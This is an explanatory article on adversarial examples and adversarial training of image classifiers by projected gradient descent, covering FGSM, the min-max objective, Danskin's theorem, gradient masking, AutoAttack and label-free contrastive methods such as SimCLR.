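# Adversarial training by projected gradient descent, with and without class labels

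## Adversarial examples and representations learned without labels

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each input slightly to raise the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered input. The usual algorithm is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, each in a direction that raises the error. The standard version measures error by comparing the network's output with a class label, such as "cat" or "truck", that a person has attached to the image. Labels cost money, and since about 2020 researchers have published versions that don't need them. These versions combine two lines of research that developed separately, one on adversarial examples and the other on learning useful descriptions of images from unlabelled data.

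### Small changes that flip an answer

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model get it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that labels a photograph of a panda "Panda" but gives a different label to a second photograph that a person cannot tell from the first.

The name "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a wrong answer of their choosing, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, classified every altered picture in one set of photographs as an ostrich. Random noise did far less harm. On handwritten digits, about half of the answers were still right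 under noise that made the digits hardly readable, but none were right under adversarial changes about sixteen times smaller.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simple account of why such small changes matter, based on a model that multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may shift every value by at most ε shifts each one in the direction of its weight's sign, so that all the shifts add up. If the weights have average size *m*, the output moves by ε*mn*, which grows with the number of values even though the limit on each value stays the same. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, so with ε at 8/255 the attacker can move the output by about 96*m*. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and, for weights of equal size, typically move it by less than 2*m*.

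Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. Their evidence was an attack that changes every input value once, by the same amount, in the direction that raises the error. The sign of the gradient gives that direction for each value. On GoogLeNet, another image classifier, a shift of 0.007 per value, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the answer for a photograph.

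The limit on the change is called the perturbation budget, written ε. An image file stores the red, green and blue intensity of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a budget of 8/255 allows each number to rise or fall by at most 8. A red value of 120 can therefore become anything from 112 to 128. The l-infinity norm of a perturbation is the size of its largest single change, and the images within the budget form an l-infinity ball. This ball is shaped like a box because an attacker can change each value across its full range independently of the others. The usual budget on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255. Even counting only whole-number values, the box around one such image can contain 17 to the power of 3,072 images, which is too many to test.

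A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it gets right. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right after a named attack has altered them within a named budget. An attack searches only a small part of the box, so robust accuracy is an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy against the worst image in it. A better attack may find errors that a weaker one missed. For example, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, passed attacked photographs through JPEG compression before they reached a classifier. At a budget of 3/255, the classifier got 52.69% right under PGD and 2.75% right under an attack designed to survive such processing.

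Results also depend on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker lacks this access and may instead build the adversarial example on a different network, hoping it transfers to the target. The taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has separate headings for white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability.

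In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples can transfer between networks. They built adversarial digits for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units and gave them to a network with layers of 100 units. The second network misclassified 20.3% of them, though it made no errors on digits with a larger amount of random noise. The first network misclassified only 6.6% of the digits built for the second. Because transfer is uneven, a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model's weights, is a harder test of robustness, and a model that looks safe under transferred attacks may fail it completely.

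### Encoders and feature vectors

Most layers of an image classifier turn pixels into a list of numbers, and the last layer turns that list into one score per class. The list is called the image's feature vector, or representation, and the layers that produce it are called the encoder. ResNet-50, a common encoder with 50 layers, reduces a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 values) to 2,048 features.

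The last layer is usually a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and predicts the class with the highest sum. Such a simple model cannot do much by itself, so if it reaches high accuracy on top of an encoder with frozen weights, the features must already separate the classes well. Researchers use this as a test of the encoder.

Someone who needs to recognise car models or bird species can train only a small new part on top of an existing encoder, which takes far fewer labelled images than training a whole network. Other parts can use the encoder's features to outline objects, estimate depth or find similar pictures.

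In supervised learning, the encoder's weights come from training on labelled images. Self-supervised learning starts from unlabelled ones. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) describes it as inventing a target for each image, then training a network to produce that target by the ordinary methods of supervised learning. An early example rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to name the angle. The angle serves as a label that nobody has to add by hand. Nobody needs the predicted angle, but the hope is that features good enough to predict it will also help with other tasks.

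### SimCLR and the InfoNCE loss

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) presents SimCLR, a method that uses the identity of the image as the target. The algorithm draws a batch of *N* images and makes two randomly altered copies, called views, of each. To make a view, it crops a random part of the image, scales it back to full size, changes the colours at random, and may blur the result. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and views of different images form negative pairs, whatever the images show. Each view has one positive partner and 2(*N* − 1) negatives, which is 8,190 negatives for a batch of 4,096 images.

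The choice of alterations strongly affects what the network learns. Crops of one photograph tend to share the same mix of colours, so a network that sees only cropped views can match them by colour and learn little about their content. Distorting the colours prevents this. When Chen and colleagues raised the strength of the distortion from one eighth to full on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the accuracy of a linear classifier on SimCLR's features rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. With the same change, the accuracy of a supervised network fell from 77.0% to 75.7%.

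Each view passes through the encoder and then through a small extra network, the projection head, which turns the feature vector into a shorter vector *z* of 128 numbers. The loss compares these vectors by cosine similarity, written sim. This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Length plays no part. For a view *i*, called the anchor, and its positive partner *j*, the loss is

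$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

The numerator grows as the anchor and its partner become more alike. The denominator sums the same quantity over every other view in the batch, including the partner, so it also grows when the anchor resembles views of other images. The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the probability the network assigns to *j* being the partner of *i*. The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, so it is close to 0 when the probability is close to 1 and large when the probability is small. Training lowers the average loss over all positive pairs, with each member of a pair serving once as the anchor. This pulls views of the same image together and pushes views of different images apart. Losses with this effect are called contrastive.

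*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced this form of loss before SimCLR, under the name InfoNCE, for an encoder that predicts later parts of a signal from earlier ones. The paper points out that the loss is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, for the task of picking the one positive sample out of a set. A supervised classifier on CIFAR-10 chooses among ten classes, while SimCLR with 4,096 images in a batch chooses among 8,191 candidate views, and the correct one is the view that comes from the same image as the anchor. If all candidates are equally similar to the anchor, the loss is the natural logarithm of their number, here about 9.0.

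The temperature τ controls how much differences in similarity matter. Suppose the partner has similarity 0.9 to the anchor and two negatives have 0.5 and 0.1. At τ = 0.5, the partner's probability is about 61%, and the closer negative contributes 69% of the two negatives' share of the denominator. At τ = 0.1, both figures rise to 98%. A lower temperature therefore concentrates the push on the negatives most similar to the anchor.

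Chen and colleagues found that lowering τ helps only up to a point. A linear classifier on ImageNet reached 58.0% accuracy with τ at 1, 64.4% at 0.1 and 59.7% at 0.05. Yet the network was better at the matching task at 0.05 (90.5% of partners identified) than at 0.1 (87.8%). Getting better at telling single images apart therefore does not always make a network more useful for telling classes apart.

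Results on the projection head support the same conclusion. SimCLR removes the head after training and keeps the encoder, because a linear classifier is more than 10 percentage points more accurate on the encoder's features than on the head's output. Chen and colleagues suspect that the head discards whatever differs between views, including information that a later task may need. To test this, they added rotation to the alterations and trained small networks to predict the angle. The networks were right 67.6% of the time using the encoder's features and 25.6% using the head's output, while guessing would be right 25% of the time.

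On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier on a SimCLR encoder reached 94.0% clean accuracy, against 95.1% for a supervised network of the same design. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a wide ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet without labels, on twelve other datasets, including food, aircraft and flowers. It did better than its supervised counterpart on five, worse on two and tied on five. With a ResNet-50 of ordinary width and a frozen encoder, the supervised version did better on all twelve, so features learned without labels come closer to matching supervised ones in large encoders than in small ones.

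*Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, which trains one network to predict, from one view of an image, a second network's output for another view. The second network's weights are a slowly moving average of the first's, and the method uses no negative pairs. A network that gave the same vector for every image would minimize the prediction loss, but Grill and colleagues did not see training collapse in this way. A linear classifier on BYOL's features reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet.

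Neither method includes adversarial examples in its loss. The random alterations are often far larger than 8/255, since a crop or a colour shift may change nearly every pixel, but training on random changes gives little protection against deliberate ones. As early as 2013, Szegedy and colleagues placed a car detector on top of a network that had learned without labels from about 10 million YouTube images, and found altered pictures of cars that the detector no longer recognised.

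Attacks on an encoder matter more when the encoder is reused. Belousov and colleagues ran white-box PGD against DINOv2, a recent self-supervised encoder, at the small budget of 3/255. Classification accuracy fell from 94.89% to 0.00%, and the score for retrieving similar images fell from 84.46% to 0.46%. They tailored each attack to its task, so these results do not prove that a single altered image would cause failures on every task. For PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures, they used a task-independent attack that only pushed the image encoder's output away from its original value. Accuracy fell less, from 95.94% to 82.44% on yes/no questions and from 77.12% to 51.79% on questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor a number.

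In *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) measured the robustness of ordinarily trained networks on CIFAR-10 as a baseline for RoCL, their label-free form of adversarial training. They used a ResNet-18 and white-box attacks at 8/255. A supervised network had 92.82% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under attack. A SimCLR encoder with a linear classifier had 91.25% and 0.63%.

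## The min-max objective and how PGD approximates it

To prevent such failures, adversarial training builds an attacker into the training objective. Early work mostly trained against a known attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) instead defined what a robust classifier should achieve and then looked for an algorithm that comes close to it.

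### The objective, from the inside out

In ordinary training, an algorithm looks for weights θ that make the average of the loss *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) small, where *x* is an image and *y* its label. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker change the image first:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\Big[\,\max_{\delta \in S}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\,\Big]$$

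The innermost part concerns a single image and a network with fixed weights. The attacker picks the perturbation δ that gives the highest loss within the allowed set *S*, here the box of changes no larger than ε. 𝔼 denotes the average of these highest losses over all the labelled images the network may be given, approximated using the training set. The trainer picks the weights that minimize this average. Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the attacker chooses after the trainer and knows the weights. Resisting one fixed collection of altered images is therefore not enough if other images in the boxes still fool the network.

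A low enough worst-case loss guarantees that no attack within the budget can succeed, including attacks not yet invented. If the cross-entropy is below 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, the network assigns the correct class a probability above one half. So if the highest loss in the box around an image is below 0.693, the network classifies every image in the box correctly.

For a deep network, however, nobody knows how to compute the inner maximum in reasonable time. The loss over the box can have many separate peaks, and climbing one of them does not reveal whether a higher one exists elsewhere. A low loss under a particular attack therefore does not give the guarantee. The outer problem is also hard because the loss is not a convex function of the weights. Mądry and colleagues trace min-max problems back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote about them from 1939. The open question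 was whether an algorithm could solve this one well enough to be useful.

### From one gradient step to many

The cheapest approach to the inner problem pretends that the loss is linear near the image. Write *g* for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Then

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

As with the linear model described earlier, the sum is largest when every value shifts by the full ε in the direction of the sign of *g*ᵢ. This gives the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on GoogLeNet, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

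$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε times the l1 norm of the gradient (the sum of the absolute values of its entries). FGSM needs only one gradient computation, but it relies on the gradient at *x*, which may be quite different from the gradient at the corner of the box where the attack lands.

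PGD takes shorter steps and computes a new gradient after each one. It starts from a random point *x*⁰ in the box and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the box to the nearest point inside it. For an l-infinity box, this means clipping each value to the range from *x*ᵢ − ε to *x*ᵢ + ε and to the valid pixel range. The method is called descent because it descends the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used the same signed and clipped steps without a random start and called this the basic iterative method.

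On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. A pixel value can therefore travel up to 14/255 in a box that is 16/255 wide, enough to reach the correct edge from nearly any starting point. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, they used 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. They kept the sign because every value with a nonzero gradient then moves by exactly α before clipping, which makes the step size easy to choose. But the sign discards the size of the gradient. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) questions whether PGD needs the sign.

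### The training loop

A complete run of adversarial training with PGD repeats the following steps.

1. Draw a batch of images and their labels from the training set.
2. For each image, pick a random starting point in the box around it.
3. Keep the weights fixed. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, move each value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip the result to the box and to the valid pixel range.
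4. Repeat step 3 a fixed number of times, for example seven.
5. Compute the loss on the altered images, with the original labels.
6. Keep the altered images fixed. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights and change the weights by a small amount against it.
7. Return to step 1 with a new batch.

The attack uses the current weights, so the altered images change as the network does. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in using several random starts per batch, since each image gets a new start the next time it comes up. With seven attack steps, each weight update takes eight gradient computations instead of one.

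This loop trains only on the altered images, while older versions also trained on clean ones. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the losses on clean and altered images equal weight. Kurakin and colleagues altered 16 of the 32 images in each batch and gave the altered ones a relative weight of 0.3.

### A worked example with two inputs

A logistic classifier with two inputs, weights *w* = (3, −1) and no bias is small enough to work through by hand. It predicts class +1 if the score *w·x* is positive and −1 if the score is negative. The margin is the label *y* times the score, so the margin is positive when the prediction is correct. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). The input *x* = (0.3, 0.6) with label +1 has a score of 0.9 − 0.6, which gives a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.554.

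With ε = 0.1, α = 0.04 and no random start, the box runs from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first input and from 0.5 to 0.7 in the second. The gradient of the loss at *x* is about (−1.28, 0.43), so each step lowers the first input by 0.04 and raises the second by 0.04.

| Step | Before projection | After projection | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0.30, 0.60) | 0.30 | 0.554 |
| 1 | (0.26, 0.64) | (0.26, 0.64) | 0.14 | 0.626 |
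| 2 | (0.22, 0.68) | (0.22, 0.68) | −0.02 | 0.703 |
| 3 | (0.18, 0.72) | (0.20, 0.70) | −0.10 | 0.744 |

The classifier misclassifies the point after the second step. The third step leaves the box in both inputs, and the projection brings the point back to the corner (0.2, 0.7). Further steps change nothing, because the projection returns the point to the same corner each time.

PGD's result can be checked exactly for a linear model. An attacker can reduce the margin by at most ε times the l1 norm of *w*, here 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4. The worst possible margin is therefore 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, which is what PGD found. FGSM would have found the same corner in one step, since the signs of the gradient are the same everywhere in the box. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that FGSM is exact for logistic regression. On MNIST threes and sevens, FGSM raised the error of such a classifier from 1.6% to 99%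 at ε = 0.25.

The example also shows the effect of using only the gradient's sign. With steps of 0.04 times the raw gradient, the first input reaches the edge of the box in two steps because its weight is three times as large, while the second input needs six. Signed steps bring both to the edge in three. When the loss is highest at a corner of the box, where every value changes by the full budget, ignoring the gradient's size can help. This may not hold if the loss has curved peaks inside the box.

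### Danskin's theorem and the update of the weights

Step 6 of the loop treats the altered image as a constant when computing the gradient for the weights, even though the worst perturbation changes as the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, gives conditions under which this gradient is still correct.

Write *g*(θ, δ) for the loss on one image and φ(θ) for its maximum over all δ in *S*. The theorem requires that *S* be compact (closed and bounded, as the box is) and that the gradient of *g* with respect to θ exist and vary continuously with both θ and δ. Then φ has a slope in every direction *h*:

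$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} h^{\top}\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta)$$

where *S*\*(θ) is the set of perturbations that reach the maximum. If only one perturbation δ\* reaches it, the gradient of the worst-case loss is simply the ordinary gradient at the attacked image:

$$\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*)$$

A small change in the weights may slightly move the perturbation that maximizes the loss. This doesn't affect the slope of the maximum loss with respect to the weights, because the loss is flat at a peak inside the box, and at a corner the limits keep the perturbation in place.

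In the logistic example, the worst-case loss is ln(1 + e^(−(*w·x* − ε‖*w*‖₁))), where ‖*w*‖₁ is the l1 norm. Its gradient with respect to *w* is −0.525 × (0.2, 0.7), the same as the gradient of the ordinary loss at the attacked point (0.2, 0.7). One update with a learning rate of 0.5 changes *w* to about (3.05, −0.82). The worst-case loss falls from 0.744 to 0.674, and the worst-case margin rises from −0.10 to 0.04, so the new classifier gets every point in the box right.

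Deep networks don't meet these conditions. Most contain ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input, so the loss has kinks where its gradient does not exist. Mądry and colleagues consider this harmless in practice, because the kinks occupy such a vanishingly small part of the space that training will almost never land on one.

PGD also finds local peaks, and none is guaranteed to be the highest. For this case, they argue that the theorem can be applied to a smaller region around a local peak, in which that peak is the highest point. The update then lowers the worst-case loss in that region, but not necessarily in the rest of the box. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact maximum and points to good results in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*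 (2023) describes a case in which an inexact maximum stops training, because a perturbation short of the maximum gives a gradient of zero.

A third gap, noticed later, is in a corollary that Mądry and colleagues drew from the theorem. They claimed that when several perturbations are equally bad, a nonzero gradient at any one of them gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this is false, and that the update can raise the worst-case loss however small the learning rate.

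*Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, a set of lecture slides by Latorre's co-author Cevher, gives a counterexample with only one weight, θ. The loss is θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ gives a loss of zero, so every δ is a maximum. With δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, so gradient descent lowers θ below zero, which raises the worst-case loss from its minimum. The original proof shows that the worst-case loss rises in the direction of the gradient and concludes that it must fall in the opposite direction, but at a kink it can rise in both directions.

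Ties of this kind may not be rare. Cevher reports in slides that perturbations optimised from different starting points for the same image stay well apart but have similar losses, and concludes that the best perturbation is typically not unique. Latorre and colleagues built a method, Danskin's Descent Direction, on the corrected reading of the theorem. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training and was more stable with this method than with PGD. PGD still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalization (a layer that rescales features using statistics of the batch), and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain why.

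Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that training may fail to converge, even for a linear classifier, if attacker and trainer take turns choosing the best response to the other's last move. Alternating between the two therefore does not guarantee convergence in general. The proof does not show that PGD training must fail, because the trainer in the usual loop takes only a small step each turn.

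The evidence for the training loop is therefore mainly experimental. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss on PGD examples fell steadily. This is good evidence that the updates lower the loss PGD finds, but they lower the worst-case loss as well only if PGD comes close to the maximum.

### The loss inside the box

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD gives the same result from different starting points. This is a weaker test than measuring how close PGD comes to the true maximum, which would require knowing that maximum. They used five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. From 100,000 random points in the box around each image, they ran PGD until the loss stopped rising and recorded the final loss. They did this for both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one.

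For each image and network, the final losses were close together, without extreme outliers, and they were much lower on the adversarially trained networks. In separate plots of 20 runs, the loss levelled off after a small number of steps. The runs ended at different peaks, about as far apart as two random points in the box and in directions nearly at right angles to one another. Along a straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above that of a random point. So the box seems to contain a great many separate peaks of similar height, and a search does about as well whichever one it climbs.

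From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is close to the best first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand all first-order attacks. They consider first-order attackers a sensible class to defend against because nearly all large optimization problems in machine learning are solved with gradients. They compare this to cryptography, where a cipher need only resist attackers with realistic computing power.

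The experiment supports the conjecture without proving it, because random starts are likely to miss a maximum that very few starting points lead to. If 3 in every 100,000 starting points led to a higher maximum, 100,000 runs would miss it about 5% of the time. If only one in ten million did, they would miss it 99% of the time. Mądry and colleagues say that isolated higher maxima may exist. They claim only that attackers using gradient methods are unlikely to find them, which doesn't certify that the network is robust.

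PGD runs that reach similar losses can also lead to different predictions, because a small difference in loss is enough to move some images across the boundary between classes. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, accuracy was 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD from one starting point and 90.4% when the attacker could try 20 starting points.

More fundamentally, the experiment measures cross-entropy, whereas an attacker wants a wrong answer. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2024) criticises the use of such a surrogate loss in the min-max problem. Cevher's slides explain that cross-entropy is only an upper bound on the error, so raising it need not raise the error itself. For example, if one perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.40 and two other classes with 0.30 each, the loss is 0.92 and the answer is still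 right. If another gives the correct class 0.48 and a single rival 0.52, the loss is 0.73 but the answer is wrong. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy prefers the first perturbation and fails. This cannot happen with only two classes, because a higher loss always means a lower margin. With more classes, the slides show that the attacker can avoid the problem by maximising the gap between the best wrong class and the correct one. Later attacks use losses of this sort, and a gradient attack with a different objective can beat PGD that maximises cross-entropy without finding a higher peak of cross-entropy.

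### Why robust networks need more capacity

Even a perfect solution to the min-max problem may be a poor classifier if the network is too small. A straight line may separate two groups of points perfectly and still cut through the boxes around some of them. A boundary that goes around the boxes has to bend more, and a network needs more capacity (roughly, more weights) to represent it.

Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a series of networks, starting with one that had 2 filters in its first convolutional layer, 4 in its second and 64 units in a fully connected layer. They repeatedly doubled these numbers and trained every network on clean, FGSM and PGD examples with a budget of 0.3. The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but when trained with PGD they gave the same class for every image. PGD training worked on larger networks, and the loss on attacked images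 kept falling as size increased.

On CIFAR-10, a residual network trained with PGD at 8/255 reached 79.4% clean accuracy and 43.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD. A version ten times as wide, trained the same way, reached 87.3% and 45.8%. The narrow network had 92.7% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so the extra width recovered much of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training but improved robustness much less.

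Kurakin and colleagues had found a similar pattern on ImageNet with Inception v3. They varied the number of filters in each layer from half to twice the usual number and divided accuracy on attacked images by accuracy on clean ones. For adversarially trained networks, this ratio rose with size and, against one-step attacks, came close to 1 at double size. Against iterative attacks, the trend was less regular and no network came near 1. Without adversarial training, the ratio was highest at a middle size and fell beyond it, so adding capacity alone does not replace training on attacked images.

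### Why training on FGSM failed

Researchers tried one-step attacks first because they take much less computation than PGD. With a large perturbation budget, the trained networks resisted the one-step attack used in training but not PGD. The narrow CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples at 8/255 had 87.4% accuracy on clean images, 90.9% on FGSM examples, and 0.0% under seven steps of PGD. The wide network had 95.1% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

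Higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones is a sign that the attack is flawed. Kurakin and colleagues had seen this effect, which they called label leaking, on ImageNet, where a network trained on FGSM examples got 76.6% of clean images right and between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM images, depending on the budget. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, and its single signed step changes the image in a simple, predictable way. The network can learn to recognise this pattern and infer the label from it, without relying much on the object in the picture.

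They say an example leaks its label if the network classifies it correctly when the attack used the true label but incorrectly when the attack did not. They also trained and tested with a one-step attack that doesn't use the true label and instead pushes the image toward the class the network considers least likely. Accuracy on attacked images then stayed below clean accuracy, at 72.0% to 73.4% against 77.3%. Label leaking also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is more varied and harder to recognise.

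Leaking is only part of the explanation. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones even when the attack had no access to the true labels, and attributes this to one-step training itself. Training with the least-likely-class attack, which avoids leaking, still did not produce robust networks. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues' network kept about 74% accuracy against that attack at a budget of 16/255, but only 1.5% when the attack took many steps.

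Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) gave a broader account in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. If FGSM is used to approximate the inner maximum, training can reduce the loss in two ways. The network can become robust, or its loss can curve so sharply near each image that the gradient there points in a useless direction. In the second case, the attack fails even though stronger perturbations still exist in the box. This is possible because the weights determine both how the network classifies images and how well the attack works.

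Their measurements on an Inception v3 network trained with one-step attacks fit this account. The perturbations from a one-step and a multi-step attack on the same image had an average cosine similarity of 0.13 for an ordinary network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one, so a single gradient predicted the worst perturbation even less well after training. The trained network's gradients were larger on average, 0.17 against 0.10, so a flat loss wouldn't explain the drop. One-step attacks computed on the trained network itself caused 26.6% errors, while those computed on an undefended Inception v4 caused 36.3%. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so this result suggests that training had made the network's weaknesses harder to find from its gradient without removing them.

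PGD makes this escape harder because it moves away from the image and recomputes the gradient at each step. With small budgets, FGSM can be good enough, since the loss is often nearly linear in a small box and both attacks end up at similar points. Starting FGSM from a random point also helps, and *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports successful training this way. Such training can still fail through what the paper calls catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images. Because the drop is abrupt, regularly testing a few training images with PGD can catch it in time to stop training.

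*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) suggests that the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation on average, and the linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. If this is right, the benefit should disappear as the box grows. At a radius of 16/255, training on FGSM with a random start gave 22.24% accuracy under a strong PGD attack, compared with 30.65% for training on ten-step PGD.

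## What labelled adversarial training achieves and costs

Mądry and colleagues tested their training loop on one network for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. The MNIST network is small, with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. After ordinary training, it classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly but only 6.4% of digits altered by FGSM. The CIFAR-10 network is the wide residual network described above. The table gives both networks' accuracy after training with PGD.

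| Attack | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 40 steps (MNIST) or 7 steps (CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD, 100 steps from 20 starting points (MNIST) or 20 steps (CIFAR-10) | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD on a separately trained copy, then transferred | 95.7% | 64.2% |

Accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, because the attack may have missed an error. Adding another attack and counting every success from either can only lower the figure or leave it unchanged. How far the measured accuracy exceeds the true value depends on whether the attack came close to finding the worst image or failed altogether.

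### Gradient masking

A common reason defences fail completely is gradient masking, in which a network has adversarial examples but its gradients don't help an attacker find them. The FGSM-trained networks in the previous section developed it during training, while other defences mask gradients by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking.

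Some of these defences process the image before classifying it, using an operation such as rounding that has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the operation as usual but computed the gradient as if it left the image unchanged. This approximation works because the operation changes the image very little. Other defences transform the image at random, so each gradient reflects a single random draw, and their attack averages the gradient over many draws. A long chain of computations can also make gradients vanish or explode, which the attack avoids by a change of variables.

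Athalye and colleagues used these techniques to reduce accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences and to 55% for the seventh. PGD training, which did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with what Mądry and colleagues had claimed.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
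- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds errors that a gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The CIFAR-10 network shows neither of the first two signs, since PGD did better than FGSM and white-box PGD did better than transferred PGD. Passing all five tests does not prove that a defence is free of gradient masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that researchers had begun to treat the list as conclusive, although some defences mask gradients without showing these signs.

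### AutoAttack

Researchers who test their own defence choose the attack's settings, and a poor choice makes the defence look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed this choice by fixing all the settings in advance. Their test, AutoAttack, consists of four attacks, and an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them.

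- **APGD with cross-entropy** is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the box. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point found so far.
- **APGD with the DLR loss** makes the same kind of search with a different loss, once for each of nine wrong classes.
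- **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and uses only the network's output scores to choose among them.

The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) addresses a weakness of cross-entropy. Write *z* for the scores that the network gives to the classes before turning them into probabilities, *y* for the correct class, and *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ for the highest and third-highest scores. The basic form of the loss is

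$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

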